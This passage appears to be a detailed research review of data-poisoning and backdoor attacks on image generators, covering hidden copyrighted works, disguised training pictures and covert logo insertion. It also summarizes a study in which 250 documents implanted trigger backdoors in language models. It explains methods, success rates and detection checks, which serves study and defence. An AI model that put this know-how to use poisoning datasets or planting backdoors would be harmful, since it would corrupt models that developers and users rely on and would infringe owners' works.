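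Two other groups have repeated the attack, with very different results. At a poisoning ratio of 10%, Guo and colleagues measured a CIR of 65.0% for Pokémon, twice the original figure, while Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, measured 14.55%, less than half the original. For Midjourney pictures, the two groups got 51.9% and 29.83%. Guo and colleagues used the best version of the model from the 100 passes, which raises the rate. Yang and colleagues attacked only ten works per setting and used other clean data and a different inpainting model. The attack works, since all three groups got copies, but the percentages depend so much on the set-up that none of them is a good estimate of the rate in other set-ups.

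Wang and colleagues raised the rate by planting a few unprotected pictures, decomposed in the same way, alongside the poison. This gave the model more examples of elements combining into a picture. At a 10% poisoning ratio, the CIR rose from 32.85% to as much as 66.29% for Pokémon, and from 47.61% to 70.24% for Midjourney. They think Pokémon gained more because Stable Diffusion 1.4 was unfamiliar with such pictures.

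### Which pictures can an attacker take apart?

SilentBadDiffusion only works on pictures that can be divided into parts with names, such as a harbour scene. This may rule out abstract paintings or a photo of fog. Yang and colleagues also tried it on emojis, characters from the manga *Naruto* and photos of birds, and it did far worse on these three collections. In many of the pictures, the elements were too large to hide in a new scene or too small for the attack to succeed. An attacker who knows this can search a large collection for suitable works.

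The researchers were looking for new test pictures partly because the Pokémon dataset had received a takedown notice from The Pokémon Company. At a poisoning ratio of 15%, the two collections they chose gave very different CIRs: 51.20% for pictures from DiffusionDB, which people had made with Stable Diffusion, and 16.78% for pictures in six artistic styles, which the researchers had made with another generator, FLUX.

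The DiffusionDB figure may overstate how well the attack works, because Stable Diffusion had produced those pictures and the attacked model could already draw similar ones. The Midjourney pictures also came from a generator. Of the collections with substantial results, only the Pokémon one consists of works that a company protects, and the three groups disagree most on that collection. Guo and colleagues say they don't know how well their defence would work on real protected pictures, and the same uncertainty applies to the attack.

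### More than one piece per picture

An attacker who plants 118 pictures can't count on all of them reaching the training set. Some web addresses go unvisited, and filters remove pictures for reasons unrelated to poisoning. SilentBadDiffusion fails completely when only a handful get through, so Yang and colleagues designed each planted picture to contribute more to the attack.

In their multi-element attack, the inpainting model paints a scene around two elements that don't overlap. In the harbour example, the lighthouse and the dog would appear together in one picture, and the boat and the umbrella in another. The model learns two links between words and elements from each picture instead of one. The drawback is that a picture with two elements may resemble the original more closely.

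A second version puts three elements into each picture but removes some of their visual information with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a standard tool of video compression. The transform rewrites a picture of N by N pixels as a sum of wave patterns. The strength of each pattern is

C(u, v) = a(u) a(v) Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) cos[π(2x+1)u / 2N] cos[π(2y+1)v / 2N]

where f(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel at position x, y, and a(u) and a(v) are fixed scaling factors. Patterns with small u and v change slowly across the picture and hold its broad areas of light and shade. Those with large values hold edges and fine texture. The researchers keep only the fine detail, so that the elements look less like the original but the model can still learn from them.

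They compared the three methods on Midjourney works with 500 clean pictures each time. The figures are CIRs.

| Planted pictures | One element each (SilentBadDiffusion) | Two elements each | Three elements each, with DCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 38.30% | 67.82% | 60.67% |
| 59 | 15.35% | 84.33% | 69.26% |
| 36 | 13.94% | 54.40% | 45.37% |
| 6 | 0.00% | 0.23% | 12.73% |

With 36 or more planted pictures, two intact elements worked best. With six, only the three-element version produced copies at a meaningful rate. Yang and colleagues conclude that the quality of the elements matters more when there are many planted pictures, and the number of elements matters more when there are few.

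The numbers are noisy. The version with two elements did better with 59 planted pictures than with 118, which suggests that chance or the choice of works played a large part. In another test in the same paper, SilentBadDiffusion reached 29.83% at nearly the same poisoning ratio that gave 15.35% here. A difference of 15 points means little, then, but the gap between 15% and 84% is probably too wide to be due to chance. The result for six pictures is less impressive than it sounds, because six among 500 is still more than 1% of the dataset. The experiment doesn't show that six would be enough among 10,000.

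The researchers added the transform to lower similarity, but the closest planted picture's average SSCD similarity score rose from 0.4083 with two elements to 0.4688 with three. They attribute the increase to the extra element. The corresponding score for SilentBadDiffusion is 0.4336, but they took it from Wang and colleagues' paper, so the comparison is rough.

Yang and colleagues see the same logic in an attack on language models. *PoisonedParrot* (2025) reports that its poisoned samples made a model reproduce a protected text about as readily as if the training data had contained 30 exact copies.

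### Pictures in disguise

Lu and colleagues start from how a claimant proves copyright infringement. Under US law, the claimant has to show that the other side had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026) describes the same two requirements and argues that training on the output of other models already undermines them. With an image generator, the obvious way to prove access is to find the work in the training data. Lu and colleagues cite *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which they say a court allowed to proceed because copyrighted pictures had turned up in LAION-5B, the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion.

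The paper aims to show that inspecting training images by eye isn't enough to tell whether they contain a protected work. The wrongdoer may therefore be the developer, who trains on a disguised work and then points to a dataset in which nobody can see it. A company could also collect such pictures unknowingly.

The method relies on the network training on compressed pictures rather than pixels. An encoder, E, turns a picture x into a grid of numbers z = E(x). If two pictures look different but have nearly the same z, training on one has nearly the same effect as training on the other. The encoder doesn't change during training, and for public models anyone can download it.

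To make a disguise, the researchers start with a harmless picture b and adjust the pixels of a copy d until they have minimized

α · D₁(b, d) + D₂(E(x), E(d))

D₁ measures how different the disguise looks from the harmless picture, and D₂ measures how far the disguise's compressed form is from that of the protected work x. The factor α balances the two. If it is too small, the protected work shows through, and if it is too large, the disguise looks perfect but the model learns nothing useful from it. Nightshade, a tool artists use against image generators, uses the same principle for the opposite purpose, to make a model worse at drawing something.

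The researchers tested three kinds of disguise, using stand-ins for protected material. They hid a large letter "A" in four photos of a water bottle, Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in sketches of houses, and the style of his *Starry Night* in watercolours. They then ran textual inversion, the form of personalization that learns a new "word" from a few pictures, on the disguises alone. The generated pictures showed the letter, the sunflowers and the swirling style. None of these appeared when the researchers used the harmless pictures without the hidden content. Copyright generally doesn't protect a style, but they included one because of the ethical dispute over imitating living artists.

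The researchers hid the letter easily but had more trouble with the *Sunflowers*. A sketch of a house on a white background didn't work at all as a disguise, so they had to draw the house over a heavily blurred version of the painting to keep its colours. To hide the style, they also had to choose the starting picture carefully. Textual inversion flips half of its pictures left to right, which damaged the harder disguises until the researchers designed them to withstand flipping.

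DreamBooth, which changes the model's weights, also recovered hidden subjects from disguises. The model still drew an unrelated scene, an astronaut riding a horse on Mars, as well as it had before this fine-tuning.

In all of these tests, the disguises made up the entire training set. The one test on mixed data trained a model that works without prompts on 1,000 clean celebrity portraits and 100 disguised ones, which were five portraits with a hidden "A", each repeated 20 times. Three of the 20 pictures it generated showed the letter. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 38%. The letter is also the easiest thing to hide. Removing duplicates would have cut the 100 disguises to five. Lu and colleagues leave open how many disguises it would take to affect a model trained on a large dataset.

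A disguise is also built for one particular encoder. A model with a different encoder would compress the disguised picture into different numbers, so the copyrighted work hidden in it would probably be lost.

### Finding a disguise

Disguised pictures are fairly easy to detect using the generator's decoder, which expands compressed numbers into a full picture. Encoding and then decoding an ordinary picture gives back almost the same picture, but a disguised one comes back as something close to the protected work, because that is what its compressed numbers describe. In Lu and colleagues' examples, sketches of houses came back as sunflowers.

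The researchers' procedure for finding a disguised version of a work in a dataset has two steps. The first is to compress the work and every picture in the dataset, then pick out the pictures whose compressed forms are close to the work's. The second is to decode those compressed forms and look at the results. In their tests, the first step alone found every disguised version with no false alarms.

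A developer who doesn't know which works to look for can still encode and decode every picture and flag those that change a lot. This test was less reliable. With a cut-off that caught every disguise, it wrongly flagged none of 100 ordinary photos when the hidden content was a style, two when it was the sunflowers, and 42 when it was the letter. A bottle with an "A" on it differs little from the same bottle without one, so the change is hard to tell from ordinary compression errors. The researchers had only three or four disguises of each kind and chose the cut-offs on those same pictures, so error rates on new ones could be higher. Some owners alter their pictures to keep models from learning them, a kind of protection that *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization* (2026) tries to defeat. The test might flag these pictures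 too, because some of the alterations also target the encoder.

Lu and colleagues made a disguise that still looked harmless after decoding, but textual inversion could no longer recover the letter. This suggests that a picture can't easily both pass the decoder check and poison the model, though they made only one attempt, with one kind of content.

### What an inspector would have to look for

All of these attackers need only supply data, but they hide the work in different places.

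| | SilentBadDiffusion (Wang and colleagues) | Multi-element attack (Yang and colleagues) | Disguises (Lu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of a planted picture | One visible element of the work | Two elements, or three reduced to fine detail | No obvious trace; its compressed form matches the work |
| Captions | Must describe the element | Must describe the elements | Play no part in the disguise |
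| Special knowledge | Where the training data come from | Where the training data come from | Which encoder the model uses |
| Largest clean dataset tested | 60,000 pictures | 500 pictures | 1,000 pictures |
| Main weakness | Needs a work with nameable parts | Same, and more of the work in each picture | Decoding reveals the work |

Searching the dataset for close copies of the whole work would probably miss every kind of poison in the table. Comparing the images' compressed forms finds the disguised images but would probably miss the picture of the lighthouse among the tulips, because its compressed form matches the painting's only in the area of the lighthouse.

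Lu and colleagues' legal proposal has the same gap. They want the law to recognize a broader form of access, "acknowledgment", whenever a training picture's compressed form is similar to that of a protected work, even if the two look different. This would cover the disguised pictures they made, but it might not cover a work that entered the dataset as 118 pictures, none of which is close to the whole work.

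## How much poison does it take, and are stronger models easier to poison?

SilentBadDiffusion, the attack that hides a protected picture in pieces, fails when the planted pictures make up too small a share of the training data. In one test, Wang and colleagues planted an average of 118 pictures per work and mixed them with between 5,000 and 60,000 clean web pictures. In another, they fixed the clean set at 10,000 and planted only some of the 118, to simulate the rest never reaching the trainer. The targets were Midjourney pictures, and each model trained on its dataset for 100 passes. The table combines both tests and sorts them by poisoning ratio. CIR is again the share of generated pictures that count as copies.

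| Planted pictures | Clean pictures | Poisoning ratio | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 5,000 | 2.34% | 25.17% |
| 118 | 10,000 | 1.19% | 15.67% |
| 59 | 10,000 | 0.60% | 6.87% |
| 118 | 30,000 | 0.40% | 4.62% |
| 36 | 10,000 | 0.36% | 3.73% |
| 118 | 60,000 | 0.20% | 1.13% |
| 6 | 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.00% |

In the first five rows, the CIR is 10 to 13 times the poisoning ratio. With 60,000 clean pictures, it is less than six times the ratio, so the attack may weaken faster than the poisoning ratio falls. Longer training might not strengthen the attack. In a run with 10,000 clean pictures, the generated pictures' similarity to the work rose for a while, then levelled off and fluctuated.

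The last row also makes it unlikely that a CIR as low as 1.13% was due to chance. There is no CIR for clean fine-tuning to compare it with, but a model whose training set was 99.94% clean produced no copies.

### One copy is enough

Even 1.13% may be enough for an owner who needs only one copy to sue. If each generated picture has the same chance p of being a copy, independently of the others, the chance of at least one copy in n pictures is

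1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.0113, that is about 68% for 100 pictures and 99% for 400.

These numbers are only an illustration, because 1.13% is an average over different works. The average would be the same if one work in 20 had a CIR of 22.6% and the other 19 had a CIR of zero, but the owner of a randomly chosen work would then have only a 5% chance of ever getting a copy, no matter how many pictures they generated. Any variation in CIR between works lowers the average chance of success below the formula's result, so 68% is an upper limit for a randomly chosen work, though a work that the owner picks could exceed it.

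The paper describes using 20 works and 100 pictures for each, which would make every average CIR a multiple of 0.05%. None of the non-zero CIRs in the table is, so at least some of the tests probably used a different number of works or pictures.

### Does the number of poisoned pictures matter, or their share?

Whether an attack's success depends on the share or the number of poisoned pictures matters a lot to anyone who trains on web data. An attacker could have taken over 40,000 pictures in LAION-400M through lapsed domains, which is only 0.01% of the dataset. That is one twentieth of the smallest share that worked for SilentBadDiffusion, but more than 300 times as many pictures as that attack used.

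In the table above, the share of poisoned pictures predicts the CIR better than their number does. Planting 118 pictures among 30,000 gave nearly the same CIR as planting 36 among 10,000.

The number of planted pictures still matters when it is very small. SilentBadDiffusion failed when Yang and colleagues planted only six pictures, though they made up 1.18% of the dataset. Wang and colleagues had got a CIR of 15.67% with almost the same share, 118 pictures among 10,000. Six pictures is only about one for each element of the copyrighted work, so each element appears against a single background, and the model probably can't learn which part of the picture the caption's phrase refers to. The model also trains on planted pictures only 600 times in 100 passes, compared with 11,800 times for the larger set. The two groups' set-ups differed, but that alone is unlikely to explain a drop to zero.

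One result fits neither explanation. In Wang and colleagues' main test, a poisoning ratio of 5%, or roughly 150 planted pictures among 3,000 clean ones, gave a CIR of 17.14%. The dilution test used fewer planted pictures and more clean ones, yet its CIR was higher, at 25.17%. Its clean pictures came from a different collection, and its larger dataset meant more training steps, since the number of passes was the same. Either difference could explain the higher CIR, and both are outside the attacker's control.

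For language models, the success of poisoning seems to depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch, planting documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

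Larger models learn from fewer examples, which might have cancelled out the dilution. But the researchers also trained the 600-million and 2-billion-weight models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the same number of poisoned documents still had a similar effect. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished chat model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger.

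This comparison can't settle the question for images. In Wang and colleagues' dilution test, the copyright infringement rate (CIR) fell from 25% to 1%, even though the number of planted pictures stayed the same and the model saw each one 100 times in every run.

The difference could depend on how often clean examples use the same words as the poisoned ones. In the language study, clean text would hardly ever contain the trigger, so adding more of it taught the model nothing that contradicted the poison. SilentBadDiffusion relies on ordinary phrases. If one of them is "red lighthouse", a bigger clean dataset will contain more pictures of other red lighthouses, which weaken the phrase's link to the lighthouse in the protected painting. If this is right, the attack's success depends on the attacker's share of the pictures whose captions use the same words.

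The logo attack of Jang and colleagues gives this idea some support. They measure the logo inclusion rate (LIR), the share of generated pictures in which a detector finds the planted logo. Without a trigger, the logo competes with every clean picture in the dataset, and the share of poisoned pictures mattered a great deal. Poisoning a quarter of the dataset gave broadly similar LIRs of 10.50% for 3,000 Midjourney pictures (about 750 poisoned) and 14.25% for 78 tarot cards (about 20 poisoned).

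They then tied the logo to a stock phrase that users often add to prompts. A poisoning ratio of 5% gave an LIR of 45.5%, about the same as poisoning the whole Midjourney dataset without a trigger. Tying the logo to one kind of object worked slightly better, at 48.5%. In both cases, there were far fewer clean pictures to counteract the poisoned ones. Neither test varied the number and share of poisoned pictures separately, and none of these studies ran the obvious experiment of diluting a fixed number of poisoned pictures, once with a rare trigger and once with a common one.

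### Are stronger models easier to poison?

Wang and colleagues claim in their paper's title that stronger models are easier to poison. They reason that SilentBadDiffusion needs a model that can combine several named things in one scene, and stronger models do this better. To test the claim, they attacked five versions of Stable Diffusion at a poisoning ratio of 10%. A lower FAE means the model produced its first copy earlier.

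| Version | CIR, Pokémon | FAE, Pokémon | CIR, Midjourney | FAE, Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 8.57% | 76.51 | 18.14% | 57.61 |
| 1.2 | 13.43% | 53.44 | 32.52% | 50.68 |
| 1.3 | 30.95% | 51.48 | 44.62% | 41.55 |
| 1.4 | 32.85% | 51.06 | 47.61% | 35.57 |
| 1.5 | 31.43% | 51.92 | 45.47% | 44.12 |

The CIR rises sharply from version 1.1 to version 1.4 in both collections. Version 1.5 has a slightly lower CIR than 1.4, which Wang and colleagues take as further evidence that more capable models are easier to poison, because an independent benchmark had rated 1.5 as marginally less capable. But the difference is only about two points, which is too small to support a conclusion with so few works. On Pokémon pictures, versions 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 have nearly the same CIR, and most of the increase comes between 1.2 and 1.3.

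The bigger problem is that the experiment can't separate a model's strength from the length of its training. All five versions have the same architecture, and developers made the later ones by training earlier ones further on pictures from LAION. Versions 1.3 and 1.5, for example, both continue from version 1.2, but 1.5 had more training. The extra training may have improved the model's ability to combine objects, as Wang and colleagues think, or it may have made the model quicker to learn from new captioned pictures of any kind. They didn't measure how well each version combines objects, so we can't tell from their data alone which explanation is right.

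Jang and colleagues compared models that differ much more, running the logo attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5, its larger successor SDXL, and FLUX, a newer model with a different architecture. The figures are LIRs for fully poisoned datasets.

| Model | Midjourney pictures | Tarot cards |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 27.63% | 44.88% |
| SDXL | 45.00% | 39.68% |
| FLUX | 23.88% | 33.88% |

Stronger models are not always easier to poison. The attack has its lowest success rate on FLUX, the strongest model tested, on both datasets, and its highest rate on the tarot cards is on the oldest model. FLUX also needed about 77 passes through the tarot cards before the logo first appeared, compared with 28 for SDXL.

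Jang and colleagues warn against comparing these rates directly, because the models differ in architecture and picture resolution. SDXL may also have learned the logos more easily because it had painted them into the training pictures in its own style. The rates don't measure quality either, and the researchers found that logos blended more clearly and naturally into the pictures from better models. The table shows that the attack works on all three models, but it doesn't support a general rule about whether stronger models are easier to poison.

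### Newer models when the attacker does the training

Most of the evidence on the newest models concerns attackers who can change the weights. Stable Diffusion 3 processes each prompt with three text encoders instead of the one in version 1.5, which might be expected to make it harder to attack. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) retrained different combinations of the three encoders so that a hidden trigger would change the picture.

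Retraining all three encoders let the attack replace the entire picture 98% of the time, compared with 70% for only the two smaller ones. Swapping one object for another worked every time with a single retrained encoder. Changing the style or an action required retraining the two smaller encoders, and retraining the third as well brought no improvement.

The attack also didn't require training many parameters. Chen and colleagues had about the same success when they stored the changes in LoRA adapters, training at most about 0.2% as many parameters as the encoders contain. Someone who can only plant pictures can't choose which encoders the trainer updates, so these results don't show how vulnerable Stable Diffusion 3 is to poisoned data.

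*Awakening the Hydra* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also assumes an attacker who trains the model. Its method, Hydra, uses a trigger word to turn one particular object into another, such as sunglasses into a sandwich. Human judges found the intended object in 98.8% of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 96.6% from SDXL and 94.7% from Stable Diffusion 3.5. The rate is slightly lower for newer models, but with about 100 judged pictures per model, the difference could be chance. The attack also succeeds too often on all three models to be a good test of which is most vulnerable.

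None of these studies tests SilentBadDiffusion on a model newer than the first generation of Stable Diffusion. The claim that stronger models copy protected works more easily is therefore based on five closely related versions from that generation.

### Several attacks on one model

People often download a model, modify it and share it again, so one model could collect poison from several attackers. To simulate this, Wang, Zhang and colleagues had eight attackers modify Stable Diffusion 1.5 one after another with the same method. Together, the attackers implanted between 50 and 500 swaps, each with its own trigger.

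With more swaps, most of the older methods failed more often or did more damage to pictures from ordinary prompts. EvilEdit, which edits the model's weights directly, succeeded 78.3% of the time with 50 swaps and 25.8% with 500. With 500, only 22.4% of pictures from ordinary prompts matched the prompt, which a user would notice quickly. Nightshade, the artists' tool, kept its success rate, but accuracy on ordinary prompts fell from 83.2% to 59.1%.

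The swaps interfere because they all pass through the same text encoder and network. Training that moves one word towards a new meaning also moves related words, some of which may belong to another attacker's swap. The model can then collapse, which researchers call "implosion".

Hydra avoids most of this by choosing triggers that disturb other concepts as little as possible. It also trains the model to ignore a trigger that appears with the wrong object. With 500 swaps, it still succeeded 97.5% of the time, and 96.6% of pictures from ordinary prompts were correct. But when other attackers then modified the model using five different methods, Hydra's success rate fell from 98.8% to 89.2%.

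Unlike all these attackers, a copyright owner who plants pictures in someone else's dataset can't choose the triggers or check the results. Wang and colleagues leave attacks on several works at once to future research. Attacking ten works would take about ten times as many planted pictures as attacking one. If two of the works each contained a red lighthouse, the same phrase would have to refer to both.

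## How can a logo appear in pictures when nobody asked for it?

An image generator can learn to add an object that no prompt mentions. Jang and colleagues, who developed the Silent Branding logo attack, first showed this with a toy shaped like the poop emoji. They fine-tuned SDXL on pictures of the toy in different places and styles, with captions that never mentioned it. When they prompted the model for ordinary scenes, such as a cozy campfire, the toy appeared in every picture.

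Captions normally help a network learn when to leave something out. If half the training pictures show a dog and their captions include the word "dog", the network learns to draw dogs mainly for prompts with that word. In the experiment with the toy, every picture contained the toy and no caption hinted at it, so the network lowered its loss by drawing the toy everywhere. Stable Diffusion picked up a similar habit by accident and sometimes draws a distorted Getty Images watermark.

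A short calculation shows what to expect when only some of the pictures contain a logo. Suppose that a share r of the training pictures contains it, and that the captions don't reveal which ones. A model that matched its training data perfectly would then draw the logo with probability

P(logo | any caption) = r

Now suppose that the attacker puts the logo only into pictures whose captions contain a certain word w. The probability for prompts with that word becomes

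P(logo | w) = p / (p + c)

where p is the number of poisoned pictures with the word and c the number of clean ones. In a dataset of 3,000 pictures, 150 poisoned ones would give a rate of 5% by the first formula. If those 150 all show backpacks, and the dataset has only 50 other pictures of backpacks, the second formula gives 75% for backpack prompts. Real models don't match their training data this well, but the experiments follow the same pattern.

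### Blending the logo in

Pasting a logo onto every picture in a dataset works badly because the trained model then draws the logo prominently on top of its own pictures, like a watermark, and users would notice.

Jang and colleagues therefore had an image generator do the editing. They first personalized it to draw the logo. The generator then lightly redrew each picture, and a detection program looked for places where the logo had begun to form. These are places where the generator is likely to draw a logo, such as the front of a T-shirt. Finally, the generator redrew only the detected spot in the original picture, matching the picture's colours and style. On one tarot card, for example, it turned the NVIDIA logo into a crown.

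Some pictures are poorly suited to hiding a logo. On a smooth snowfield, for example, the logo either stands out or fails to form at all. The researchers therefore favoured busy pictures and dropped those in which the logo kept looking unrealistic. An attacker who prepares a whole dataset can be just as selective.

### How often the logo appeared

The main tests used eight logos that the researchers generated for the purpose. Invented logos show the effect of poisoning more clearly than famous ones, because unpoisoned models already draw famous logos without being asked. In *What's Pulling the Strings?*, Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025) checked 79,200 pictures of everyday objects from nine generators by hand. When the prompt asked for a girl drinking a can of cola, 40.6% of SDXL's pictures and 59.4% of FLUX's showed a clearly recognizable brand logo. Asking for no brand didn't reliably lower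 the rate, and for laptops it raised FLUX's from 24.4% to 59.4%.

Chang and colleagues blame these logos on biases in web data, where a few brands dominate the pictures of some products. Because logos can appear this way without poisoning, a Coca-Cola logo in a generated picture is only weak evidence that someone attacked the model.

The next table gives the results for SDXL without any trigger, averaged over the eight invented logos. LIR is again the share of generated pictures with a detected logo, and FAE is the number of training passes before the first detected logo.

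| Poisoning ratio | LIR, Midjourney pictures | LIR, tarot cards | FAE, Midjourney pictures | FAE, tarot cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.50% | 14.25% | 28.00 | 82.25 |
| 50% | 25.63% | 21.25% | 19.50 | 42.50 |
| 100% | 45.00% | 39.68% | 10.38 | 28.00 |

The LIR is 0.40 to 0.57 times the poisoning ratio in all six cases, so the model draws the logo about half as often as the first formula predicts. A small detail like a logo is probably harder to learn than a toy, and the detector may also miss some logos.

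The FAE figures are less reliable because each comes from four pictures per pass and a single prompt for each dataset. That may explain why the tarot model in the first row took 82 passes on average to produce its first logo in this test, although its LIR had already reached 14.25% after 50 passes.

If the LIR stayed at half the poisoning ratio for much smaller ratios, poisoning 1% of a dataset would put the logo into one generated picture in 200. Poisoning 0.01%, the share of LAION-400M that an attacker could once have taken over for 60 dollars, would put it into one in 20,000. The real rate would probably be even lower, since a network might never learn a logo that appears so rarely in its training data. The trigger-free attack therefore suits a shared dataset that the attacker has prepared, and makes little sense for someone who controls a small share of web data. It also weakens if the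 person who downloads the dataset adds clean pictures. Adding an equal number would halve the poisoning ratio and, judging by the table, roughly halve the LIR.

### A common phrase or object

An attacker can use far fewer poisoned pictures by tying the logo to a stock phrase or a common object. Jang and colleagues tested this on the Midjourney pictures by either adding a phrase about picture quality to the captions of the poisoned pictures or putting the logo only into pictures of backpacks. The figures are LIRs.

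| Poisoning ratio | Stock phrase | Backpacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 65.0% | 78.5% |

This version is a backdoor, because the logo depends on words in the prompt. A user would hardly notice the difference, since someone who asks for a backpack hasn't asked for a logo either. But the attack still needs enough poisoned pictures. When they made up 1% of the training set, or about 30 pictures, the logo inclusion rate (LIR) was below 10% in both tests.

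Chang and colleagues got a similar result with a real brand and an even smaller share of the data. They collected 125 pictures of Pepsi, captioned them as "cola" and repeated them to make 500. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on these and 100,000 ordinary captioned pictures, so the poisoned pictures made up about 0.5% of the data. After four passes through the data, 3.4% of the pictures generated from prompts with the word "cola" had a clear Pepsi logo. After ten, 54.8% did. The unpoisoned model had drawn no clear logos in 160 pictures of cola, so the planted pictures almost certainly caused the change.

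The model had probably seen Pepsi cans during pretraining, which may have made the logo easier to learn than an invented one. Two ordinary steps in preparing data would have weakened the attack. Removing duplicates would have cut the 500 pictures to 125. New machine-written captions could have undone the link to "cola", because the captioning program that Chang and colleagues used had named Pepsi, and they had to edit the name out. A filter that only checks whether captions match pictures would not have helped, since "cola" correctly describes a can of Pepsi.

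A captioning program can't identify an invented logo by name. It might overlook the logo, or it might write "a backpack with a red logo". In the second case, the model could learn to draw the logo mainly when a prompt asks for one. Jang and colleagues kept the original captions in their trigger-free tests, so their results don't show how well the attack would work on recaptioned images.

### Would anyone notice?

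Jang and colleagues tested whether people would spot the altered pictures by asking participants to act as trainers choosing pictures for a dataset. Participants were warned that some pictures might have been manipulated. Each person saw 25 poisoned pictures, all with the same logo, mixed with 25 originals, one at a time. Participants rejected at most 1.5% of the poisoned pictures as manipulated, about the same as for the originals, but they easily caught logos that the researchers had pasted on.

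The researchers also put the same questions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can analyse pictures. It rejected slightly more of the poisoned pictures than people did, but it also rejected nearly as many originals. It did better when the researchers asked it about several pictures together, because it could then detect the repeated logo.

These tests measured whether a picture looked manipulated, not whether anyone saw the logo. A participant may well have seen an emblem on a mug and thought it belonged there. That would be enough for the attacker, who wants people to see the logo without becoming suspicious. Jang and colleagues cite psychological research finding that people come to prefer things they have seen repeatedly, but they didn't test whether their pictures had this effect.

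Training on the poisoned pictures worked almost as well as training on the originals, so a user would have had little reason to complain. A score for how well pictures match their prompts was 0.313 after training on the poisoned Midjourney pictures and 0.314 after training on the originals. For the tarot cards, similarity to the intended style fell from 0.880 to 0.872.

The researchers also checked the detector used to measure the LIR. They showed people the logo and generated pictures in which the detector had found it, then asked whether it was there. People agreed with the detector in 85% of cases, and so did GPT-4o. If the other 15% were false alarms, the highest LIR for SDXL without a trigger would drop from 45% to about 38%. The researchers didn't check pictures in which the detector had found nothing, so the number of logos it missed is unknown. They say it can overlook highly stylized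 ones.

### From one model to the next

People share generated pictures online, and others train new models on them. Jang and colleagues tested whether a logo could spread this way by fine-tuning a fresh model on the output of a poisoned one. In all four trials, the second model also produced the logo, though less often. Its logo inclusion rates were 43%, 41%, 35% and 7%, compared with 51%, 48%, 43% and 18% for the first model.

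A logo that is common in the first model's pictures therefore appears almost as often in the second model's, while a rarer one becomes much less frequent. A training set in which 51% of the pictures had the logo produced an LIR of 43% here, compared with 25.63% for the half-poisoned Midjourney set. The researchers attribute the gap to the different logos. Another possible reason is that the first model mostly reproduces the logo in forms that such models learn easily.

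In these trials, the second model trained only on pictures from the first, and nobody removed any of them. On a real sharing site, those pictures would be mixed with many from other sources. The poisoning ratio would be much lower, and the logo would probably disappear after a generation or two unless its owner kept adding pictures that contained it.

### Brands built into the model

An earlier attack, *BAGM* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023), required control of the generator itself. In the paper's hypothetical scenario, a fast-food chain pays a technology company to show its brand whenever a prompt contains the word "burger". The researchers collected 1,376 stock pictures of branded products and linked burgers to McDonald's, coffee to Starbucks and drinks to Coca-Cola.

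The researchers altered the generator in three places. The first is the program that splits a prompt into units before the model reads it. Changing it amounts to secretly rewriting the prompt and leaves the model's weights untouched. The second is the text encoder, and the third is the network that removes the noise. The researchers fine-tuned the weights of these two on 250 pictures per brand. Someone could also distribute these weight changes as a LoRA adapter.

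They tested each version on three generators, using prompts from a large collection of ordinary picture captions. A classifier then labelled each picture as the brand, the ordinary product or something else, whichever it matched best. The table shows how often that label was the brand.

| Altered part | Stable Diffusion | Kandinsky | DeepFloyd-IF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt processing | 47.2% | 69.8% | 87.5% |
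| Text encoder | 87.9% | 68.7% | 71.4% |
| Image network | 75.7% | 59.8% | 66.8% |

These figures probably overstate how often a user would see a logo. The increases Vice and colleagues report imply that the classifier also chose the brand for roughly 14% to 22% of pictures from the unaltered generators. Success rates ranged from 8% to 39% on their stricter measure, which required a captioning program to mention the brand when describing the picture. A captioning program can easily leave out a small logo, so the true rates probably lie between the two measures.

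Rewriting the prompt worked best on DeepFloyd-IF, which suggests that this model had already learned the brands well. A dishonest operator can therefore advertise a famous company without training anything. Rewriting the prompt won't work for an unknown company because the model has to learn its logo first, so Silent Branding is more useful to a new company than to one like McDonald's.

### A hidden logo that an editor brings out

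Many people now make a picture with one model and then ask another to change it. Sun, Hon and colleagues (2026) found in *Generate "Normal", Edit Poisoned* that this lets an attacker delay the logo's appearance. The first picture contains a logo in a colour almost identical to the background. The user sees nothing unusual and asks a trusted editing model, for example, to add a handbag to a person's hand. The editor then draws the handbag with the logo clearly visible on it.

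A hidden logo can appear because the editor processes and redraws the whole picture, even when the user wants only one small change. The researchers think that the editor picks up the logo's faint shape and treats it as part of the request. The attack works much better when the new object suits the logo. In a test with 100 pictures that contained a hidden Mercedes-Benz star, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash drew the star in 45% of cases when asked to add a car, but in only 4% when asked to add a bag. The attack also worked much better on plain backgrounds than on busy ones, where the faint shape competes with other detail.

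In the first version of the attack, the attacker runs a cheap or free image service. The service steers its pictures towards plain backgrounds and adds the faint logo to the finished picture, so it doesn't need a poisoned model. Sun and colleagues tested four famous logos and two invented patterns, with 100 pairs of generation and editing prompts for each. After editing, the logo was visible in 52.3% of pictures from Gemini and 36.5% from OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Without the attack, the average was 2.7%. The famous logos appeared more often than the invented patterns, presumably because the editing models already associated them with products.

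The researchers chose editing prompts that suited each logo, so the rate would be lower across all the edits that users request. They also based their claim that people can't see the hidden logos on a formula for the smallest difference an average viewer notices, and didn't show the pictures to anyone.

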